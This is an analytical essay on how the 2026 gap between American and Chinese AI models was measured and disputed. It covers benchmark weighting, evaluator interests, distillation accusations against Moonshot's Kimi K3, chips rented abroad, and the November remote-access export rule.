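Most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks on which CAISI tested V4 Pro:

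| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | – | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 97% |
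| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 96% |

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) object to CAISI's assessment for this reason. They point out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

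These three of the nine benchmarks make up half of the total score, because CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight and divides that weight equally among the subject's benchmarks. The hacking and puzzle benchmarks each count for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counts for a tenth. The three mathematics benchmarks, where V4 Pro nearly ties, together count for a fifth.

CAISI replies that it fixed its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks for their results. This is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but the suite still reflects someone's view of what matters. It gives hacking a fifth of the weight, which is reasonable for a security agency but not for a company choosing a model to summarise documents.

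CAISI's other defence is that it used tasks developers could not have trained on. Once a benchmark is public, its questions or close imitations can get into a model's training data, and the score then partly measures memory. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation has not published.

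V4 Pro scored seven points below GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, but 34 points below it on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained for the public test. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones. The gap is widest on the hacking benchmark, which is public, so test secrecy can't explain that result.

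Outsiders can't check private tasks, so they have to trust that CAISI's tasks are fair and that its software didn't fail more often with one model than with another.

CAISI also changed its set of benchmarks after testing V4 Pro. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a second hacking benchmark. The two assessments shared eight benchmarks, and on seven of them the models scored within about two points of each other. Yet CAISI judged V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, released that December. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, which explains some of the difference, but the change of benchmarks may account for part of the fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six.

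A more basic objection to giving each model a single ability score is that one number can only average its different skills. V4 Pro, for example, is close to the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an alternative that gives each model four ability scores.

The statistics were also designed for human exams. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that models' abilities may be clustered rather than spread smoothly. CAISI itself helped write a methods paper for NIST warning that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on hidden assumptions or fail to measure uncertainty properly. The 28-point margin depends on the assumption that each system has a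 single underlying ability.

### Elicitation

An AI model needs software called a harness to run commands, read files and try again after a mistake. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness and the same token limit. Brand and Lambert argue that developers train their models to work in more elaborate harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so simple ones make them look weaker than they are. Results from such setups suggested that models couldn't yet move an application to another programming language. But models had already done this with Bun, a widely used programming tool, in about a million lines of changes.

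This is a strong argument that CAISI's scores are too low, but a weaker one that its estimate of the gap is too large, because American models may also do better in their own harnesses. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That rules out a badly installed model, but because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, it doesn't show that the harness was good enough for hacking or programming.

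The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how much such details matter. CAISI used the developer's prompt for formatting answers to mathematics problems. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower, a larger difference than that between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on any mathematics benchmark. UK AISI admits that it made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.

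### Unreleased models

CAISI's eight months run from one release to another, but labs often finish a model well before they release it. The gap between the dates on which the models were finished is

gap at completion = gap at release + American delay − Chinese delay

If, hypothetically, OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for three months and DeepSeek had held V4 Pro back for one, the eight-month gap would become ten months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Mythos, an Anthropic model that preceded the public Fable 5.

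Outsiders know even less about Chinese delays. Michael Kuiken assumes that China's best is "behind the curtain". That could be true of some labs, and if so, the real gap is smaller than the measured one. CAISI also has better access to American models than to Chinese ones. American companies gave it versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, and its July tests included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched through a special programme rather than as an ordinary product. CAISI can test a Chinese model only when the developer makes it available.

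### Cost

The ability score does not account for price. UK AISI compared the cost of running Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The two models had similar success rates on short hacking tasks. An attacker with $85 could attempt the simulated network attack once with Opus 4.5 or about 70 times with V4 Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computing costs.

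CAISI reports cost separately and uses a different comparison, between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, and the differences across all seven ranged from 53% less to 41% more. In September 2025, CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, so DeepSeek had become more competitive on cost within seven months.

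A buyer may reasonably prefer a model that is eight months behind but much cheaper. The amount of compute a model uses for each answer also matters for export controls, because a lab that needs less can serve more customers with the chips it has.

### The evaluator's interests

CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win, and is the industry's main contact in that government. When Lutnick announced its first results, he said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which promoted American AI as much as it reported a finding. A large gap also makes the Commerce Department's export controls look effective, as the department's low estimate of Huawei's output did.

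CAISI doesn't seem to have simply written what its superiors wanted. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent, and that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. Its results also agree with other evaluations. UK AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Cloutier and colleagues used benchmarks for programming, web research and office work, and found that GLM-5.2 had overtaken GPT-5.2 after six months. Their comparison is perhaps the better check, because Britain is an American ally and UK AISI works with CAISI.

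Other sources also have interests. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported a gap of around 3% in October, the lowest on record.

### Epoch AI, Stanford and the size of the gap

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which resembles CAISI's but assigns a difficulty to each benchmark as a whole and not to each task. The main estimates can be set side by side:

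| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models | V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
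| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | 2025 models | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |

UK AISI found that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing, while Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly. Both may be right, because they measured different abilities over different periods. Some of the best open models of 2023 and 2024 were American, so Epoch AI's figures for open models are not figures for China.

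Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends on a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model must score strictly higher, the average gap is six months. The gap can also be calculated from the scores themselves. The average difference was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, a rate at which it takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

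The same data therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months. Epoch AI adds that its method probably understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Percentages can be misleading on scales like these, so 2.7% is not necessarily negligible beside a gap of eight months. Epoch AI's gap of 8 points is only about 5% of the top score of roughly 158, because Epoch AI fixed its scale by assigning 130 points to one older model and 150 to another. If it had assigned them 30 and 50, the same gap would be about 14% of the top score, even though the models' abilities would be unchanged.

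### Why one gap can shrink while another grows

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a workshop paper from MIT (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that whether a gap is widening or narrowing can depend on the measure. It compares a leader and a follower whose compute grows exponentially, but more slowly for the follower. The follower's compute grows even on a fixed budget, because chips and training methods improve for everyone.

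A measure is called "meek" if the leading developer's and the follower's scores eventually converge, and "mighty" if they don't. Any measure with a maximum is meek. For example, a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so the leader's score eventually stops rising and the follower's catches up.

A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the leader's compute grows as bᵗ and the follower's as aᵗ, the logarithms are t × log b and t × log a, so the gap between them grows steadily. Taking logarithms again gives log t + log(log b) and log t + log(log a), which always differ by the same amount. The gap closes for any measure that grows more slowly than this.

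An invented example shows both results. Suppose a model must get every step of a many-step task right. Its chance of success is (1 − error rate per step) raised to the number of steps. One measure is how often the model completes a 10-step task. Another is the number of steps in the longest task it completes half the time, which is roughly 0.69 ÷ error rate per step.

| | Error rate per step | Success on 10 steps | Longest task at 50% |
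|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, year 1 | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Follower, year 1 | 2% | 82% | 34 steps |
| Leader, year 3 | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Follower, year 3 | 0.3% | 97% | 231 steps |

The gap in success rate on 10-step tasks shrinks from about nine percentage points to two, while the gap in the length of task the models can complete grows from 35 steps to 462. Newspapers could therefore accurately report either that the follower had nearly caught up or that it had fallen further behind.

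The right measure depends on the model's intended use. If a certain level of skill is enough to help a novice make a weapon, the important measure is when the follower reaches that level. If the aim is to automate research projects that take months, the length of the tasks a model can complete matters more.

The difference in capability between two labs can grow even when the gap in months stays the same. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lab eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long. If the leader's models can complete 16-hour tasks, the follower's can complete four-hour tasks. Eight months later, those lengths are 64 and 16 hours, so the difference has grown from 12 hours to 48 while the follower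 is still eight months behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" although Chinese models were fewer months behind than before.

The proofs by Fogelson and colleagues concern the long run, and the researchers acknowledge that a gap that must eventually close can widen first. The proofs also assume that better training methods reach everyone, which becomes less true if leading labs keep their best ideas secret.

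### Months and export controls

A gap in months is most useful for estimating how long a rival will take to gain a capability once an American lab has it. UK AISI measures the gap because defenders can use that time to repair their systems before anyone can download a model that can attack them. If repairs take a year and the gap is four to seven months, the government knows it has to start them sooner or find another form of protection.

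The measured gap is much less useful for judging whether the export controls work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls, takes V4's weakness as evidence that they do. He may be right, but officials would see the same eight-month gap whether the controls had kept it from being two months or had changed nothing. To tell which happened, an official needs an estimate of what Chinese labs would have done with more chips. Liang Wenfeng's complaints about the chip ban and Beijing's shortage of compute are better evidence on that than V4 Pro's score.

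Officials considering a chip sale also need to know about the future, but CAISI reports how many months ago American models were at the Chinese level. The blogger scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. For Chinese models in July 2026, he estimated a backward-looking gap of about five months and a forward-looking gap of nine to 11 months to the level of Mythos Preview. The forward-looking figure is closer to what officials need, but it is a forecast and depends partly on how many chips they decide to sell.

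A model's score also doesn't indicate how many copies of it a country can run. V4 Pro would score 800 whether China had enough chips to serve a million users or a hundred million, so measuring the capability gap can't replace estimating a country's total compute.

Policy is also slow compared with these gaps. Washington took a year to correct the connection-speed limit in its 2022 chip rules, longer than nearly every gap in the table above. A rule that officials justify with this month's figure will mostly affect models that nobody has tested yet. By late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was raising the possibility of a gap of up to nine months.

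American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates, including CAISI's, that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article appeared on 17 July, 11 weeks after CAISI published its V4 Pro evaluation and a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

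## Kimi K3 and the dispute over how China keeps up, 2026

The American intelligence agencies had given no public figure for the gap that spring. In its annual threat assessment of March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that it aimed to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030, a goal Beijing had announced in its 2017 plan. The agencies gave AI far more prominence than in 2024 or 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But their section on AI doesn't mention any Chinese lab or model, distillation, or the ways a Chinese company might use chips it can't legally buy. An official who read it would have learned that China was a serious rival, which few officials doubted by then. (The agencies offered policymakers more in classified form, and that may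 have been better.)

Officials could get estimates of the lead elsewhere. CAISI published its eight-month estimate in May. On 15 July Tarun Chhabra, who ran national security policy at Anthropic, told the Aspen Security Forum that the lead was six to nine months and that "we actually do have a pretty good handle" on it (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). As a Biden official, he had helped take the idea of the chip controls to the Commerce Department. He added that the lead could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models, which would mean that distillation had halved it. The report of his remarks gives no method for these estimates, and Anthropic competes with the companies he was accusing.

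Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day.

### Eleven days in July

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article. According to some accounts, Moonshot claimed that K3 had closed much of the gap with the best American models, while others report that it claimed K3 rivalled them at a fraction of the cost.

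On 17 July, stock indexes in South Korea and Taiwan closed down more than 6% and Japan's fell 4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). An index of chip companies ended the week about 10% lower, though chip shares had been volatile before K3 appeared. One market analyst calculated that estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth had fallen by $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

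Investors feared, as they had in January 2025, that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for chips. K3 was poor evidence for that. At one byte per parameter, it fills 2,800 gigabytes of memory, about as much as 20 H200 chips have. Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens, more than some versions of the American flagship models cost.

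The two episodes compare as follows:

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent estimates of the American lead beforehand | Two or three years (spring 2024) | Six to nine months |
| From release to the fall in share prices | 7 days | 1 day |
| From release to the first official test results | 253 days | 7 days |
| From release to public weights | Same day | 11 days |

American beliefs needed much less revision in 2026, but the language was just as dramatic. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* on 22 July that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", to the surprise of many in Washington. Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had just previewed a strong model of its own. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

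Some of this confusion came from judging the gap on the day of a release, when it is smallest. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model that matches a four-month-old American one, and no Chinese lab does better for six months. The gap grows from four months to ten and averages seven, which is also Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. K3's position slipped in the same way, and by mid-September Artificial Analysis ranked it ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, according to the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

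On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, publicly accused Moonshot of building K3 using banned chips and Anthropic's Fable. The official test results came out on 23 July, and Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July.

### What the joint assessment measured

UK AISI and CAISI tested only the model's hacking ability, and only with a selection of tests, because of how Moonshot hosted it. One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking full control of it. The other test was the simulated company network on which UK AISI had already tested GLM-5.2.

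| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws exploited to take full control | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was therefore the best open-weight model at hacking but well behind the best American ones. The difference in taking full control is too large to be luck, because a model with even a 10% chance on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about once in 75 tries. K3's one complete network attack in ten attempts is weaker evidence, since its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It does show that K3 can sometimes carry out such an attack unaided, though the network had no defenders and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. The evaluators had switched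 off the American models' safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

McGuire said a week later that the results put K3 "closer to six months behind" in hacking. The text published by UK AISI and CAISI, as updated in August, gives no figure in months, so he may have taken his from their chart of trends, where K3's position depends on ExploitBench alone. He also contrasted the results with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable with Fable, but that claim was about performance in general. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had been close to the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking, and K3 could have been similar. The assessment was good evidence that K3 was more than a few weeks behind in hacking, but it did not establish how far behind K3 was in other areas.

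The six-month figure nevertheless lasted. At Harvard in October, Jake Sullivan put the American lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). This was the low end of the range Chhabra had given the day before K3 came out. Americans now roughly agreed on the size of the gap and argued more about why it wasn't larger.

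### Distillation

In his post, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models and switched access methods to avoid detection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly. In an April memorandum, the White House had already made similar accusations against Chinese companies in general. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the practice "IP theft". Chhabra said that each week Anthropic was closing millions of accounts that helped with distillation.

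Chinese developers distil American models, and some have published papers about it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to labs short of compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question put to an American model.

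A rough calculation shows that distillation can't replace training a large underlying model, which takes most of the compute. If each of the university's examples were 2,000 tokens long, the whole set would contain about 21.5 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Even a million distilled answers of that length would total 2 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of V3's training data. Distillation mainly helps with the later stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can teach a model to reason or to write code in a particular way. Because it requires so little data, it is also hard to stop. A lab can spread its questions over many accounts that look like ordinary customers.

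There is much less public evidence about K3 itself. McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, and that its style resembles Fable's. But K3 could have picked up both from Claude's writing on the internet. The same problem weakened OpenAI's argument about R1's phrasing. A fair test would be to ask many models, including some whose developers nobody suspects, which model they are, and check whether K3 answers "Claude" far more often than the rest.

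Anthropic's logs would be better evidence, since they record which accounts asked what and when. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers were complaining about the lack of evidence the day after Kratsios's post. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called K3 "pretty good" but thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

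On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The agencies' agreement makes the accusation more credible if they examined the evidence separately, but much less so if they all relied on the same American labs' records.

Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, and American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Chinese government documents encourage distillation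 to put cheap AI into factories, but Reuters found none that told companies to distil American models.

Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. The US official said Washington believes it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official may have seen classified evidence. The other two probably know more about what happens inside the labs, but may have wanted to make the labs look good.

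### American chips in Thailand

Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that the United States doesn't allow Chinese companies to buy, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. He wrote "likely", and didn't say in that sentence that the chips had trained K3. Nine days later, McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot reached K3's level by training it on banned chips in Thailand. He left out the doubt, as the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq had done.

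Whether Moonshot broke the law depends partly on whether it bought the chips or rented them. Commerce had confirmed on 31 May that its licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But if a Thai company owns the servers and a Chinese lab uses them over the internet, no chip passes to a Chinese owner. Many people saw this as a gap in Commerce's powers, and on 12 January the House of Representatives passed a bill to close it, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called renting compute through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for anyone trying to get round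 the controls on physical chips.

Officials therefore knew about the method at least six months before K3, even if they didn't know about this lab. Anyone who thought compute was decisive had reason to worry about chips that a Chinese lab could use without owning, so the case shows that having a good model of the field is different from acting on it.

Sullivan said at Harvard that China produces about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. Either he or the student reporters seem to have confused the number of chips with processing power, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's processing power is close to 4% of Nvidia's.

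The second number would mean that nine-tenths of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from foreign chips. That is hard to reconcile with the House committee's figure that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, which leaves a quarter for all other countries. For both figures to be right, Chinese labs would have to be renting many chips abroad, some of them perhaps in the United States. Sullivan may have meant only the newest chips, or something else by "effective share". But even if the true figure were only 15%, most of China's compute would still come from foreign chips, and rules about foreign data centres would matter more than Huawei's output.

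### China's own research

Some researchers Shen interviewed pointed to K3's technical innovations. The general case for this explanation is strong. DeepSeek described its savings in enough detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic, and Chinese research shifted towards efficient methods after the 2022 controls. Borrowing also goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) lists prominent American developers that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, which they would be unlikely to do if those models were merely inferior copies.

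In K3's case the argument depends partly on the dispute about chips. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, writes that the model attracted attention because it came close to the best American systems with comparatively limited computing resources. If Moonshot actually trained K3 on a large cluster of GB300s, the same score is evidence of much less ingenuity. Four days after the release it was still unclear which chips the company had used, so people who praised its efficiency were assuming that its resources were limited. Kratsios contradicted that assumption two days later.

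### What each explanation implies

The three explanations support different policies, and each suits somebody:

| Explanation | Policy it favours | Who benefits if officials believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Stricter checks on who uses American models, and penalties for labs that evade them | American labs, whose rivals look like copyists |
| American chips abroad | Licences for foreign data centres, and more enforcement | Designers of the chip controls, which then failed through evasion and not through bad reasoning |
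| China's own research | Less reliance on controls, and faster adoption and defence at home | Chinese labs, and Nvidia, which wants to sell to them |

Nvidia's chief executive drew the last conclusion, saying the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not ban it. The people Rush Doshi called "downplayers" had made a version of the second argument about DeepSeek in 2025.

McGuire's view fits more than one row of the table. He believes the accusations of distillation but doubts that the United States can fully stop it, so he recommends cutting Chinese labs off from American compute, which they need for the stages of training that distillation can't replace. His reasoning is sound if distilled data makes each chip more productive, because a lab that distils then loses more capability with each chip it loses than one that doesn't.

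The same interaction makes it almost meaningless to ask for the main reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lab is six months behind. Without distillation it would be 12 months behind, without foreign chips 14, and without its own research 20. Distillation then accounts for six months, chips for eight and research for 14. These add up to 28 months, which is more than the lab would have been behind in any of these cases. An official could say that distillation had halved the American lead, a Chinese engineer could say that the lab's own research mattered more than twice as much, and both would be right. Chhabra's estimate, like the official's claim, covers only what might happen if distillation stopped. It doesn't compare the effect of distillation with the effects of chips and research.

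The useful figure for choosing a policy is how many months a measure would add to the lead, given how much distillation or renting it would actually prevent. If account checks stopped a third of the distillation in this example, they would add two months, assuming the effect is proportional. Nobody in the public dispute offered an estimate like that.

### Whether to ban Chinese models

By the end of July the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models such as K3, which would go well beyond the House committee's 2025 proposal to keep them out of government. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred the Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones.

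Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on such models. McGuire thought nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models in general, and that the discussion was about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open.

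A ban would do little about any of the three explanations, because Moonshot would lose some American revenue but keep its chips, researchers and distilled data. It also wouldn't protect American networks from K3, because anyone abroad could download the weights after 27 July and a criminal in the United States would ignore the law. Its clearest effect would be to protect American labs from cheaper competition. One reason to want that, according to McGuire, is that companies won't spend billions on training if rivals can copy the results for almost nothing. Security is a reason to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, but a narrower rule could do that. The administration doesn't appear to have adopted a general ban by early December.

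### The rule of 19 November

The government acted on chips instead. On 19 November it began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

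"Significant" means more than 12 million units of what Commerce calls total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 manages about 990 trillion at 16 bits, so it scores roughly 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 chips of the same speed. With 760 chips, it would have needed nearly five months. A model that requires ten times as much computation would take four years to train on 760 chips, and would be well out of date by then. The limit is therefore high enough for ordinary business use and small models, but too low for training frontier models.

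A lab might try to get around the rule by renting 700 chips in each of ten places, but the rule counts data centres together if they are linked so that they work as one. The lab could still use ten unconnected sites to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, but it would struggle to train one large model on them. The rule's drafters understood the technology and avoided a loophole like the one in the 2022 chip limits.

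The rule is weaker on compute that Chinese companies already rent. Data centres that were supplying it before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is much less serious for a company that already has enough Nvidia chips than for one that wants to keep buying them. Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements significant but contestable, which also makes it somewhat less clear that any renting by Moonshot broke the rules.

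K3 was probably not the main cause of the rule. The House had passed its bill six months before the model appeared, and Commerce had issued its guidance on subsidiaries in May. The law firm Wiley also calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The accusation about Thailand may have made the rule more urgent and may explain why Thailand is on the list.

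*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments seldom say publicly that someone else wrote their rules, and Commerce had spent much of the year approving H200 sales, so the wording may well reflect a disagreement within the administration. The announcement came three days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen.

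### How Beijing read the American models

There is much less public evidence of what Chinese officials thought of American models in 2026. The clearest example, described by ABC News, is a 13 September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI makes it easier to find and "weaponize" software weaknesses, and warned that some countries and groups could now carry out complex hacking. He also worried about deepfakes and threats to China's political system.

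Chen's view of hacking agrees with what UK AISI and CAISI had measured in July, when the best American models got most of the way through the simulated attack. Chen runs an intelligence agency and gains from alarm about foreign threats, as his American counterparts do. But his published concern was what others could do to China with existing models. The article, as reported, does not mention how many months China was behind, the question that had occupied Washington all summer. Other Chinese leaders have called for faster development and self-reliance, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 suggests that they meant it.

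### Whether the faster assessment changed a decision

The speed with which UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 does not appear to have changed any decision. Kratsios made his accusation before the results appeared, although he could have seen them in advance. The September advisory concerned Chinese labs' methods, not their scores. The November rule originated before K3 and would have made as much sense whether China was three months behind or nine.

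The assessment may have helped prevent a bad decision. In the week after the release, people who believed the lead had vanished could have pushed through a hurried ban. By the end of the month, experts such as McGuire had an official result to cite against them. This was an improvement on January 2025, when people argued without any government measurement. But the companies' letter against restrictions and the many American businesses already using Chinese models explain the absence of a ban at least as well.

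The results were more useful to network defenders. They came out four days before anyone could download K3 and included a warning that it could sometimes break into a small, weakly protected network by itself. That gave defenders enough time to check that the obvious fixes were in place, but not to make many new ones.

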